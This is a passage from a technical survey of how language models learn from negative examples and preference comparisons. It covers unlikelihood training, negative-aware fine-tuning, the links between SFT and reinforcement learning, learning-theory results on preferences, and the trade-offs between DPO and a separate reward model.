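Welleck and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages by always choosing the most probable word. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text, and lower is better.

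| Training | Repeated four-word sequences, % | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2 | 25.6 |
| Penalty on earlier words | 28.3 | 26.9 |
| Penalty on repeats in the model's own text | 13.7 | 25.4 |
| Both penalties | 5.8 | 26.7 |
| Human text | 0.6 | |

The penalty on the model's own repeats worked better than the penalty on earlier words, and it took only 1,500 updates after original training of up to 150,000. People preferred the model with both penalties to the original in 82% of comparisons. A simpler way to reduce repetition is to sample randomly from the original model. Compared with that method, crowdworkers preferred the model with both penalties 59% of the time, which was not statistically significant, although a group of language researchers preferred it 83% of the time.

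The method needs errors that a program can easily recognise in the text, which includes repetition but not false statements. The rule for repetition is crude because it penalises all earlier words, and about half the words in the human text had already occurred in the preceding 128 words. The rule therefore discourages many correct words, which may explain the slightly higher perplexity.

### Labelling outputs in the prompt

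Conditional training keeps the SFT loss and adds a label $c$, such as "good answer" or "bad answer", to the input:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)\right]$$

The model learns to write both good and bad answers, each labelled as such, and users then ask for good ones. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a request for a good answer would produce the same distribution as SFT on the good answers alone. Bad answers can help only because the model uses the same parameters for both kinds. For example, a failed solution to a maths problem may still show how to read the question and set up the equations, and the label lets the model learn this without treating the whole solution as correct.

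Agents are models that act in several steps and use tools, and their failed attempts often contain useful steps. In *Learning From Failure*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) added a note to each prompt indicating whether the attempt that followed had succeeded. On maths and question-answering tasks, training on labelled failures as well as successes worked better than training on successes alone.

In *SpeechAlign*, which tested speech generation, SFT with quality labels didn't reduce the word error rate, whereas DPO did. Training with these labels doesn't directly lower the probability of a bad output when the user asks for a good one, so the model has to learn what the label means.

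Chain of Hindsight (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) puts outputs of different quality in the same training text. An example might contain a question, a bad answer labelled as bad, and then a better answer labelled as good. The model can then learn to write the better answer with the worse one in its context. This method uses the same comparisons as DPO but trains with an SFT loss, so even paired data don't require a preference loss.

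### Errors as something to explain or classify

In critique fine-tuning, the input is a question and a complete, possibly wrong answer, and the target is a critique of that answer. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) used GPT-4o to write the critiques and reports that the method beat SFT by 4 to 10% on six maths benchmarks and matched SimpleRL, a reinforcement learning replication of DeepSeek-R1 that used 140 times as much computation.

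The models were tested on solving problems, so learning to criticise solutions helped them write solutions. But a critique contains much more information than a right-or-wrong label. It can identify the faulty step and explain how to correct it, which in effect shows the model an example of GPT-4o reasoning well. The relevant baseline for judging how much the errors themselves contribute is therefore SFT on GPT-4o's own solutions. Critiques also cost more than labels, especially if people have to write them.

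A simpler target is a single word that classifies the input. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning or Contrastive Learning?*, trained models to rerank search results by scoring each candidate document's relevance to a query. With SFT, the model learned to answer "yes" for a relevant document and "no" for an irrelevant one. The contrastive loss instead raised the relevant document's score relative to those of several irrelevant ones. Both methods used the same documents, including the irrelevant ones.

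SFT averaged 58.09 on a benchmark of 40 datasets, compared with 56.40 for contrastive training. To find out why, Dai and colleagues split each gradient into a direction and a weight that sets the size of the step. Giving contrastive training SFT's weights raised its score by 1.48 points, while giving it SFT's direction raised it by 0.59. The contrastive weights depend on how the documents compare with one another, so they are often very small and can shrink once the relevant document scores well above the others. SFT treats each document separately and continues to correct the model's errors on it.

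This shows that labelled negatives can work well without a contrastive loss, but the result is for reranking, not generation. The model answers a question about the irrelevant document and never has to write it or avoid writing it. Each negative example is therefore an ordinary demonstration in which the correct answer is "no".

### Turning wrong answers into a likelihood loss

Negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT) applies to generation itself. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, start from a model that answers the same question many times while a program checks the answers. Let $r$ be the share that are right. Every answer is either right or wrong, so the model's output distribution is a mixture of two parts:

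$$\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) = r\,\pi^+(y \mid x) + (1-r)\,\pi^-(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi^+$ is the distribution of the model's right answers and $\pi^-$ is the distribution of its wrong ones. In the earlier model with three outputs, A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If A and B are right, $r$ is 0.8. A makes up 62.5% of the right answers and B makes up 37.5%, while every wrong answer is C.

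SFT on the right answers trains the model towards $\pi^+$. But because $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $r$ are known, any estimate of $\pi^+$ also gives an estimate of $\pi^-$. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^+$ and rearrange:

$$\pi^-_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) - r\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{1-r}$$

This is the implicit negative model, which is a formula rather than a second network. NFT trains it to make the observed wrong answers as probable as possible, which it can do only by making them less probable under $\pi_\theta$. In the example, the implicit negative model initially gives C a probability of 0.2. If training halves C's probability under $\pi_\theta$ to 0.1, the implicit negative model's probability for C rises to 0.6. If training lowers C's probability under $\pi_\theta$ to 0, it rises to 1.

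With $\rho = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$, the losses for a right and a wrong answer are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{right}} = -\log \rho, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{wrong}} = -\log \frac{1-r\rho}{1-r}$$

The loss for a wrong answer has a minimum at $\rho = 0$, unlike the gradient ascent loss. At the start of training, the downward push from a wrong answer is $r/(1-r)$ times as strong as the upward push from a right one. If the model is right once in four attempts ($r = 1/4$), the push from each wrong answer is a third as strong as the push from the right one, so the three wrong answers together balance the right one.

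Chen and colleagues also give more weight to hard questions. With one of their weightings, the pushes in this case become about 1.7 for the right answer and −0.6 for each wrong one, the same as the GRPO advantages for one right answer out of four. They prove that NFT, which comes from supervised learning, and GRPO, which comes from reinforcement learning, have the same gradient as long as the model trains on answers it has just generated. The methods differ only when the answers come from an earlier version of the model. GRPO then drops the gradient once the model has moved too far from that version, while NFT reduces it gradually.

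They also prove that training on wrong answers alone would lead to $\pi^+$, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. SFT on right answers has the same target, so wrong answers help here, as they did with Zhu and colleagues' losses, because training uses only a limited number of answers to each question.

Chen and colleagues tested this on about 17,000 maths questions, using the same data and general settings for each method. The scores are averages over six maths benchmarks. SFT on right answers here means repeatedly generating answers and training on the correct ones, as in RAFT. DAPO is a later variant of GRPO.

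| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| SFT on right answers | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| DPO, repeated rounds | 48.9 | not tested |
| GRPO | 49.5 | not tested |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |

Adding wrong answers without pairs raised the smaller model's score by 3.4 points, whereas DPO, which also used wrong answers, scored only 0.6 points higher than SFT. In this experiment, the model could benefit from wrong answers without pairs or a preference loss, and it gained little from them under DPO. SFT on right answers also made the models' outputs less varied over time, while NFT made them more varied, which is consistent with what Zhu and colleagues saw when they trained on wrong answers.

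Right answers still account for most of the improvement, nearly 80% of NFT's gain for the larger model. The gap between NFT and SFT was wider for that model, at 6.4 points, and Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models benefit more from negative examples. But the smaller model had already received specialised maths training, so size wasn't the only difference. The researchers also found that penalising wrong answers too heavily worsened performance, so they capped the penalty. *DiffusionNFT* later used NFT's approach for images.

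### SFT as reinforcement learning

NFT builds a supervised method that uses wrong answers. Other researchers argue that ordinary SFT is already a form of reinforcement learning. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, consider a dataset from which somebody has removed the bad outputs. They give each output a reward $R$ of 1 if it stayed in the dataset and 0 if it didn't. Reinforcement learning would maximise the chance of producing a good output, which they rewrite as an average over outputs from the original source, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

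$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\rho R], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Since $\rho$ is always at least $1 + \log\rho$, it follows that

$$J(\theta) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[R \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \text{constant}$$

Outputs with a reward of 0 contribute nothing, so the remaining objective is SFT on the outputs that passed the filter. SFT therefore raises a lower bound on the success rate. The argument assumes that no reward is negative, that the source can produce everything the trained model can, and that training starts from the source distribution. If people wrote the outputs, a model must first learn to imitate the whole unfiltered dataset so that it can stand in for the source.

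The bound is exact at the start, when $\rho$ is 1, and gets looser as the model changes. When an output has become ten times less probable, $\rho$ is 0.1 but the bound uses −1.3. As a result, SFT heavily penalises making any good example much less probable, even if the model has other good answers. In the three-output model, any mixture of A and B maximises the reinforcement learning objective, whereas only 62.5% A and 37.5% B maximises the SFT objective.

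On this account, SFT should become less effective as the model moves away from the source of its data. Qin and Springenberg address this by giving more weight to examples that have become more likely under the model during training, while limiting extreme weights because they make training unstable. They report 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, or 20 of its 30 problems, and say this beats standard SFT on the same data. So SFT may gain some of the advantages of reinforcement learning without negative examples. Another version uses graded labels without turning them into pairs, by repeating each example according to its quality score.

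*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) describes a related problem with individual tokens. It shows that the SFT gradient is equivalent to a reinforcement learning gradient in which the reward for a demonstrated token is inversely proportional to the model's probability for it. A token with a probability of 1% therefore has a reward 50 times as high as one with a probability of 50%, so a few unlikely tokens can dominate training. The paper proposes multiplying each token's loss by its probability. Like Qin and Springenberg's method, this reduces the influence of demonstrations that are unlike what the model would write.

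The same mathematics shows why SFT can't use wrong answers simply by giving them a reward of −1. The lower bound no longer holds, and the objective has the same problem as gradient ascent. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that removing negative examples prevents this but tends to keep the model closer to the source of its data. The model can then improve less before it needs new samples.

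### SFT as reward learning

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, connect SFT to DPO instead. They begin with a model that should match the distribution of the demonstrations without moving too far from a reference model. They convert this into a search for a reward function, and for each reward function the best model is given by the formula behind DPO. If total variation, half the total difference between the probabilities, measures the mismatch, the objective reduces to

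$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Because the reference model doesn't change during training, SFT can be seen as raising the implicit reward of each demonstration, and DPO as raising the difference between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected outputs.

The derivation replaces a function that belongs to total variation with a simpler one, which is strictly correct only for rewards between −½ and ½. Implicit rewards can easily fall outside that range. The derivation also assumes that the starting model is optimal for some initial reward. This assumption is harmless because any model is optimal for its own implicit reward, but that fact also makes the connection between SFT and implicit rewards less informative. Training on any data changes a model's implicit reward, so a change after SFT doesn't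 mean that the model has learned which outputs are bad.

On this account, the reference model appears in the SFT objective only as a constant, so nothing in the loss keeps the trained model close to it. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted that smaller training steps during SFT would give better results after DPO. They also derived SFT losses from two other measures of mismatch, and these losses do limit how far the model moves from the reference. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length.

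| SFT version | Llama 3 8B, SFT | Llama 3 8B, then DPO | Mistral 7B, SFT | Mistral 7B, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual learning rate | 5.8 | 17.3 | 5.7 | 15.6 |
| Smaller learning rate | 6.3 | 19.4 | 6.7 | 21.5 |
| Pearson loss | 5.1 | 20.1 | 6.2 | 23.1 |
| Squared Hellinger loss | 4.8 | 19.6 | 6.5 | 23.6 |

Smaller steps helped both models, and the two alternative losses gave slightly worse results after SFT but better results after DPO. Choosing the SFT model with the highest score may therefore not produce the best final model. These results don't confirm the theory, however, because Ren and Sutherland had already found that longer SFT worsens likelihood displacement during DPO, and smaller steps might help for the same reason. The benefit also depended on the method and the test. With SimPO, a preference method that needs no reference model, a smaller SFT learning rate reduced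 Mistral's score on Arena-Hard, another test of general helpfulness, from 22.6 to 14.9.

If SFT and DPO learn the same kind of reward, it should be possible to run them together. Wang and colleagues tried a combined loss, which performed poorly, and also tried alternating between the two methods. After the third round of DPO, the model's length-corrected win rate was 13.3%. The next round of SFT reduced it to 5.1%, and another round of DPO did not restore it. Pang and colleagues, by contrast, improved DPO for maths by adding SFT on the same chosen answers that DPO used. Wang and colleagues used separate datasets for SFT and DPO, so the demonstrations may have undone some of what the model learned from the preference pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that a combination could work better when the demonstrations represent the best behaviour.

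### What pairs still provide

In maths and other tasks with a reliable checker, models can learn from errors without preference optimisation. But apart from Chain of Hindsight, these supervised methods need each output to be judged separately, either by a program that detects repetition or checks an answer, or by an annotator who decides whether the output is good. Many tasks have no clear threshold for "good". Two competent summaries of the same article might both receive that label even if every reader prefers the first. Scores from 1 to 5 would preserve more of the difference, but annotators would have to agree on what a 4 means and apply it consistently to thousands of articles. With a pair, they only have to say which summary is better.

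A pair also compares two outputs for the same input, which controls for the input's difficulty. A model trained on individual outputs labelled "good" or "bad" may partly learn to associate those labels with the difficulty of the question, because answers to hard questions tend to be worse.

NFT and GRPO achieve something similar by generating several answers to each question. Before any extra weighting, NFT's push against a wrong answer is 4 times as strong as its push towards a right one if the model is right 80% of the time, but only a quarter as strong if it is right 20% of the time, so a mistake on an easy question counts for more than a mistake on a hard one. Both methods work without preference pairs, but they need several answers to the same question and a way to tell which are right. If developers can judge only that one answer is better than another, they still need comparisons,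 although they don't have to train on them with the DPO loss.

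## What does theory say that comparisons and negative examples add?

In an experiment, a badly chosen learning rate or an undertrained baseline can hide or exaggerate what the rejected outputs contribute. Theorists avoid this problem by studying settings simple enough to work out exactly how much a model can learn from each kind of data. These simplified settings leave out most of what happens in a real language model, so the assumptions behind each result matter as much as the result.

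In some cases negative examples add nothing. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, analyse a simplified version of SPIN, the self-play method that treats demonstrations as chosen outputs and the model's own answers as rejected ones. In their version, every demonstration gets the same upward push, every answer gets the same downward push, and the answers always come from the current model. They prove that the average update is exactly that of SFT on the demonstrations. The downward pushes cancel because probabilities always sum to one:

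$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Suppose the model with three outputs gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A push of size 1 against A lowers A's logit by 0.5, while a push against B or C raises it by 0.5. The model writes A half the time and B or C the other half, so pushing against whatever it writes leaves A's logit unchanged on average. The same is true of the logits for B and C.

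SPIN itself uses a logistic loss, which weights pairs differently as training proceeds, and takes its rejected answers from the model at the start of each round. At that point all pairs have equal weight and the rejected answers are the current model's own, so on average each round begins as SFT. The rejected answers start to matter only as the model moves away from its starting point. Nobody has judged these answers, so they contain no information about the target, whereas a judgement of which output is better can contain some.

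### What a preference reveals about a distribution

Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences*, calculate how much a preference can add. Their learner sees pairs of samples from an unknown distribution, and each pair has a label showing which sample is more probable under it. Using the samples alone corresponds to SFT. They analyse how quickly the learner approaches that distribution, whereas Geng and colleagues' logistic-regression argument was about whether weak pairs point in the right direction.

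Suppose a bell curve has a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, which is actually 0. In a pair consisting of −0.4 and 1.0, the more probable value is the one nearer the mean, so a label in favour of −0.4 shows that the mean is below their midpoint, 0.3. Another pair might show that the mean is above −0.2. After $n$ pairs, the mean must lie between the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit.

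The midpoints cluster around the true mean, and the nearest ones get closer to it as $n$ grows. The average gap between the two limits is about $2\sqrt{\pi}/n$. The sample mean of the same $2n$ values has a typical error of $1/\sqrt{2n}$, which shrinks much more slowly.

| Pairs | Typical error of the sample mean | Length of the interval left by the preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.035 |
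| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.00035 |

A hundred times as much data makes the sample mean ten times more accurate, but it makes the interval a hundred times shorter. Jourdan and colleagues prove that error falls as $1/n$ for normal distributions and for Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak, and that no method can improve on this rate except by constants and factors that depend on the number of dimensions.

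The speed depends on labels without mistakes. The most informative pairs have a midpoint close to the true mean, so their two values are almost equally probable. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, with log-probability as the score, they label these pairs almost at random. Error then falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, as it does without labels, and only the constant improves. For the bell curve, the information calculated by Jourdan and colleagues implies that 100 pairs with noisy labels are as informative as about 117 without labels, which reduces the error by about 8%. That gain holds only for very large datasets. In their simulations, with up to 10,000 pairs, the estimator that used noisy labels did worse than the one that ignored them.

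Even with perfect labels, the error falls at the faster rate only if the estimate agrees with every label. The logistic loss, which DPO also uses, lets an estimate violate some labels to fit others better, and with this loss the error still falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The benefit of comparisons also depends on the number of unknowns. For a bell curve in $d$ dimensions, the guaranteed error scales as $d^{3/2}/n$, which beats the usual $\sqrt{d/n}$ only when $n$ exceeds roughly $d^2$, or about a million pairs for 1,000 dimensions. In simulations with 20 dimensions, an arbitrary estimate that agreed with all the labels did badly when data were scarce. The most reliable method took all the estimates that agreed with the labels and chose the one that made the samples most probable. For bell curves, Jourdan and colleagues prove that this method is never worse than the sample mean. Like a preference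 loss with an added SFT term, it uses both the samples and the comparisons.

The theory assumes that both outputs in a pair come from the target distribution, but the preference pairs used in fine-tuning usually come from the reference model or from other models. Jourdan and colleagues suggest that repeated rounds of on-policy training would come close to meeting this assumption if they worked perfectly, but they don't claim that their estimator is practical for language models. Annotators also disagree on about a quarter of comparisons, so real data is closer to the noisy case.

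Text raises a further problem because it consists of separate outputs, not points on a continuous scale. In the three-output model, perfect labels soon establish that A is more probable than B, and B more probable than C. Further labels then add no information, so they can't distinguish probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which have the same order. Jourdan and colleagues leave the value of preferences for such distributions as an open question. Labels are sometimes useless on a continuous scale too. Under an exponential distribution, the smaller of two values is always more probable, so the label gives no information about the parameter.

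Preferences can therefore contain information that samples lack, and under ideal conditions they can contain a lot of it. But the conditions that produce the large gain differ so much from DPO's that the result can't explain why DPO sometimes beats SFT.

### What positive examples can't rule out

An older branch of theory, based on a framework E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967, is about whether a learner can ever succeed, however long it takes. In this framework, a language is a set of valid strings, and the learner knows a list of candidate languages that includes the true one. The learner sees an endless stream of examples and succeeds if it eventually chooses the true language and never changes its answer again.

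Suppose the strings are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are valid or exactly one is forbidden. The learner sees only valid numbers, and eventually sees every one of them. If it always guesses that everything is valid, it is wrong whenever a number is forbidden. If it always guesses that the smallest number it hasn't yet seen is forbidden, it eventually finds any forbidden number, but when there isn't one it keeps changing its guess forever. No rule works in both cases, because a finite list of valid numbers can't show whether a missing number is forbidden or just hasn't come up yet.

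Labelled negative examples make the task easy, because the learner can guess that every number is valid until it sees one marked as invalid. Gold proved that this kind of data is enough for any countable list of candidates, as Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*. In 1980, Dana Angluin found the exact condition for learning from positive examples alone. Each candidate must have a finite set of members that doesn't fit inside any smaller candidate contained in it. The example fails this condition because any finite set of numbers also fits a language that forbids some other number.

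But a generative model only has to produce valid strings, not identify the language. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that positive examples are enough to do this for any countable list of infinite languages. In the example, after seeing $n$ numbers, the model can write the smallest number above $n$ that it hasn't yet seen. Once $n$ passes the forbidden number, every output is valid, although the model never finds out whether a number was forbidden or which one it was.

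The weakness of this strategy is that the model stops writing small numbers it hasn't seen, most of which are valid. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that, for most lists of candidates, a model can't learn from positive examples alone to avoid invalid strings and still be able to produce every valid one. The proof covers a large class of models, including those that predict one token at a time. In the example, if a model could produce every valid number and nothing else, the one number it couldn't produce would be the forbidden one. That would solve the identification problem, which can't be solved from positive examples alone.

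Negative examples remove the obstacle for any countable list of candidates. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback after pretraining could therefore be crucial for reducing hallucinations, here meaning invalid outputs, without making a model's output repetitive.

Karbasi and colleagues, among others, have studied hallucination detection in this framework, and the same difficulty arises in the example. Suppose a model can write any whole number, and a program has to decide whether the model ever writes an invalid one. The program would have to know whether some numbers are invalid, and valid examples alone can never show that.

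These results concern what happens eventually, so they give no reason to expect a benefit from 10,000 or even 10 million negative examples. They also define validity and coverage very strictly. A language model that samples from its full softmax distribution gives every text a nonzero probability, so by this definition it can always hallucinate, whatever its training data. Rejected outputs also aren't necessarily negative examples in Gold's sense. When an annotator picks the better of two accurate summaries, the rejected one is still valid.

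Zhu and colleagues saw a similar loss of variety when they trained on correct answers alone, but it probably came from sampling only a few answers to each problem, not from this theoretical limit.

### Pairs without an order

Comparisons can also be weaker than positive examples. Li and colleagues consider pairs in which exactly one member is valid, but the learner doesn't know which. Such data arise when people can tell that two items belong in different groups but can't name the groups.

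Suppose the valid numbers are either all the even ones or all the odd ones. One valid example is enough to tell which. But if a learner sees the pairs 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, without being told which number in each pair is valid, both possibilities fit equally well however many pairs it sees. Li and colleagues prove that when the data contain no mistakes, a learner can identify strictly fewer collections of languages from such unordered pairs than from positive examples. The same holds for generating valid outputs.

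Mistakes can reverse the advantage. Suppose exactly one number is forbidden, say 7, and the list of valid examples may contain one error. The list could then include every number, so it would look the same whichever number was forbidden. With unordered pairs, every correct pair contains 7, because it is the only invalid number. Only false pairs, such as 4 and 9, leave it out. A learner can therefore count how many pairs leave out each number and choose the number with the lowest count. It will eventually be right as long as the number of false pairs is finite.

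Unordered pairs aren't better in general, however. Li and colleagues prove that when the data may contain a fixed number of errors, each kind of data lets a learner identify some collections that it couldn't identify from the other kind.

Li and colleagues point out that DPO's pairs give a different signal because they are ordered. If the chosen output were always valid and the rejected one always invalid, each pair would supply a labelled positive and a labelled negative example, which is more than either positive examples or unordered pairs provide. When an annotator gets the order wrong, both labels are wrong, but the pair still contains one valid and one invalid output. Ordinary DPO can't use that information because its loss depends entirely on the order.

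### When SFT, DPO or a reward needs the least data

It is easier to compare how much data different methods need when all the labels come from the same source. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studies a writing assistant whose users correct its drafts. The corrected text can serve as a demonstration. It also forms a preference pair with the original draft, and the amount of editing gives a numerical penalty from which a model can learn a reward.

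The analysis assumes that users are more likely to turn a worse text into a better one than the reverse, in proportion to the probabilities an ideal model gives the two texts. It also assumes that every edit has a probability of at least γ of producing the best possible text. The table gives the amount of data that is enough to come within ε of the ideal, leaving out constants and the term for the chance of an unrepresentative sample. $N$ is the number of candidate models that training chooses between.

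| Method | Sufficient number of edits | Error that more data can't remove |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the edited texts | $\log N/\varepsilon^2$ | up to about $(1-\gamma)D$ |
| DPO on drafts and edits | $\dfrac{C}{\beta^2 s^2}\cdot\dfrac{\log N}{\varepsilon^2}$ | none |
| Reward from the amount of editing | $\dfrac{\log N + K\,m\log M}{\varepsilon^2}$ | none |

SFT imitates the edited texts, so it reproduces any faults that users left in, and more data can't remove this error. Editing removes at least a fraction γ of $D$, the distance between the original model and the ideal one. If γ is 0.1, as much as 90% of that distance may remain.

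DPO does not have this limit, because it learns from the direction of the change. It depends instead on coverage, or how well the data represent the outputs that matter. The coefficient $C$ compares a candidate model's error on pairs like those it would generate itself with its error on the pairs in the dataset. If $C$ is 10, the first error can be ten times the second.

Learning a reward requires a different kind of coverage, measured by $K$. This is the squared ratio of an output's probability under the ideal model to its probability under the original model, averaged over the original model's outputs. Suppose the ideal model always gives the same answer. If the original model gives that answer half the time, $K$ is 2. If it gives the answer 1% of the time, $K$ is 100, and the second part of the data requirement is 50 times as large. The other two quantities, $m$ and $M$, measure how complex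 the possible cost functions are and how many there are, so a simple cost takes fewer edits to learn.

Misra and colleagues conclude that DPO can need much less data than SFT when coverage is good, but their formulas don't really support this. DPO's requirement is SFT's multiplied by $C/(\beta^2 s^2)$. Here $s$ is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the highest confidence about a preference that any candidate model can reach, so $s$ is at most a quarter. With β at 0.1, the factor $1/(\beta^2 s^2)$ is at least 1,600, and it rises to about a million if a model can reach 99% confidence. The formulas also give the amount of data that is sufficient, not the amount that is necessary, so they can't show which method needs less. They do support the narrower claim that DPO can reach a quality that SFT on incomplete corrections can't.

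Misra and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B as the assistant and another language model as the user. One version of the user edited a draft to suit all of its hidden style preferences, while a less thorough version edited for only some of them. All the final tests used the thorough user. The table shows how much the user still had to edit relative to the length of the draft, so lower is better.

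| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the theory predicts, SFT did worse when the edits were incomplete, and DPO did not. SFT on the edited texts is the SFT-on-chosen baseline here, so the original drafts evidently helped in three of the four cases. In the fourth, DPO left the summaries worse than no training did. The DPO models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, even after the researchers tried many settings. The theorems don't cover that kind of failure. Combining the SFT and DPO losses worked far better on summaries than using either alone, as it did in Pang and colleagues' maths experiments, but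 on emails it had no advantage over DPO. The researchers didn't test reward learning, because the version in their theorem is impractical to compute.

### DPO or a separate reward model

A difference between DPO and the reward-model method affects how many comparisons a developer has to buy. We can't tell from it what the rejected outputs add, because both methods learn from chosen and rejected outputs.

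Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compared the two for simple models that score each output by a weighted sum of its features. With $d_R$ features in the reward model, $d_P$ in the language model and $n$ pairs, the error from limited data is

$$\text{reward model: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

DPO's error seems to fall faster, but both methods have a further error proportional to β, because the penalty keeps the model near its reference. Lowering β reduces this error but increases the rest of DPO's error. With β set to balance the two, DPO's error falls as $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. If the language model has four times as many features as the reward model, DPO therefore needs about four times as many pairs. DPO has an advantage when no reward in the chosen family matches people's judgements. The reward-model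 route then has an error that more data can't remove, whereas Nika and colleagues show that DPO can limit its error through the choice of β.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, found that DPO can need more data even when both models have the same features. They consider outputs of two tokens, $a$ and then $b$. People's judgement of the first token depends on only $k$ of its $d$ features, much as a buyer may choose a phone mainly by its price. A reward model needs to find only those few features. A language model has to choose the first token before it knows the second, so it has to learn a different quantity:

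$$q(a) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{b\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid a)}\Big[e^{\,r(a,b)/\beta}\Big]$$

This is a kind of average of the rewards that could follow from $a$, and it depends on which second tokens the reference model is likely to write. Even if the reward depends on only a few features, $q$ may depend on all of them.

In this construction, the reward model's squared error falls as $k\log d/n$, while DPO's can't fall faster than $d/n$. With $d = 1{,}000$ features, of which $k = 10$ matter, $k\log d$ is about 69, so the reward model needs roughly a fourteenth as much data as DPO, ignoring constants.

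That comparison relies on a reward estimator limited to $k$ features. Finding the best set of features would mean checking more than $10^{23}$ sets in this example. The practical alternative penalises large weights, but its error is guaranteed only to be at most $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The proof for DPO applies only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, or a million pairs here. At that size, the practical estimator's guarantee is 0.008, while the lower limit on DPO's error is 0.001. The theorem therefore doesn't establish an advantage for the practical estimator, although it may do better than its guarantee. Shi and colleagues expect the same problem with outputs of three or more tokens, but they don't extend the proof to them.

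Their small-scale experiments fit the general idea. They trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on between 1,000 and 9,000 preference pairs about helpfulness or safety. With fewer pairs, a separate reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward. In other runs, they weakened either the language model or the reward model by freezing some of its layers. Using a separate reward model worked better when the language model was weakened, and DPO worked better when the reward model was weakened.

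### Why judging may be easier to learn than writing

In principle, a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs it was trained on, and sampling new outputs doesn't add human judgements. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the reward model and the language model can express the same set of rewards, and training finds the best solution, then training directly on the pairs and training through a reward model produce the same language model. They then examine why the results differ in practice.

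The researchers trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. After running DPO on human preference pairs, they had the model write 25 new summaries of each post. A reward model trained on the same human pairs picked the best and worst of each 25, and they ran DPO again on these new pairs. The summaries improved without any new human judgements. A second pass over the original pairs helped less. Nearly tripling the number of posts with new summaries made almost no further difference, so the benefit didn't come simply from having more examples.

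Swamy and colleagues attribute the improvement to a generation-verification gap, which means that recognising a good output is simpler for a model to learn than producing one, although this does not reduce the annotator's work. In a maze, a judge only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas someone walking the maze must know which way to turn at every junction. A few comparisons may be enough to learn the judge's rule but not all the turns. Reinforcement learning or further DPO can then use the rule to find a good path.

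Several measurements fit this explanation. The reward models were more accurate than DPO's implicit rewards on held-out human comparisons, although both had started from the same SFT model and trained on the same pairs. Much smaller reward models picked the best of several summaries almost as well as a reward model the size of the language model.

The researchers also predicted that the advantage should disappear in two cases, and tested both. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, so writing one should be about as simple as judging one. The extra round with the reward model raised the win rate by about one percentage point at most. In the second, they judged summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written reference. A judge has to know the reference to score a summary this way, and a model that knows the reference can write it. The extra round didn't help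 at all in this test.

A two-word summary may leave little room for improvement, which would also explain the first result. This explanation is less likely for the second result, because another pass of ordinary DPO still raised the ROUGE-L score slightly. Tang and colleagues saw a similar advantage for on-policy training and attributed it to the fresh samples themselves. Swamy and colleagues reply that labels from a reward model can't add information beyond what is in the pairs used to train it, but they claim only that they found less evidence against their own explanation than against the others.

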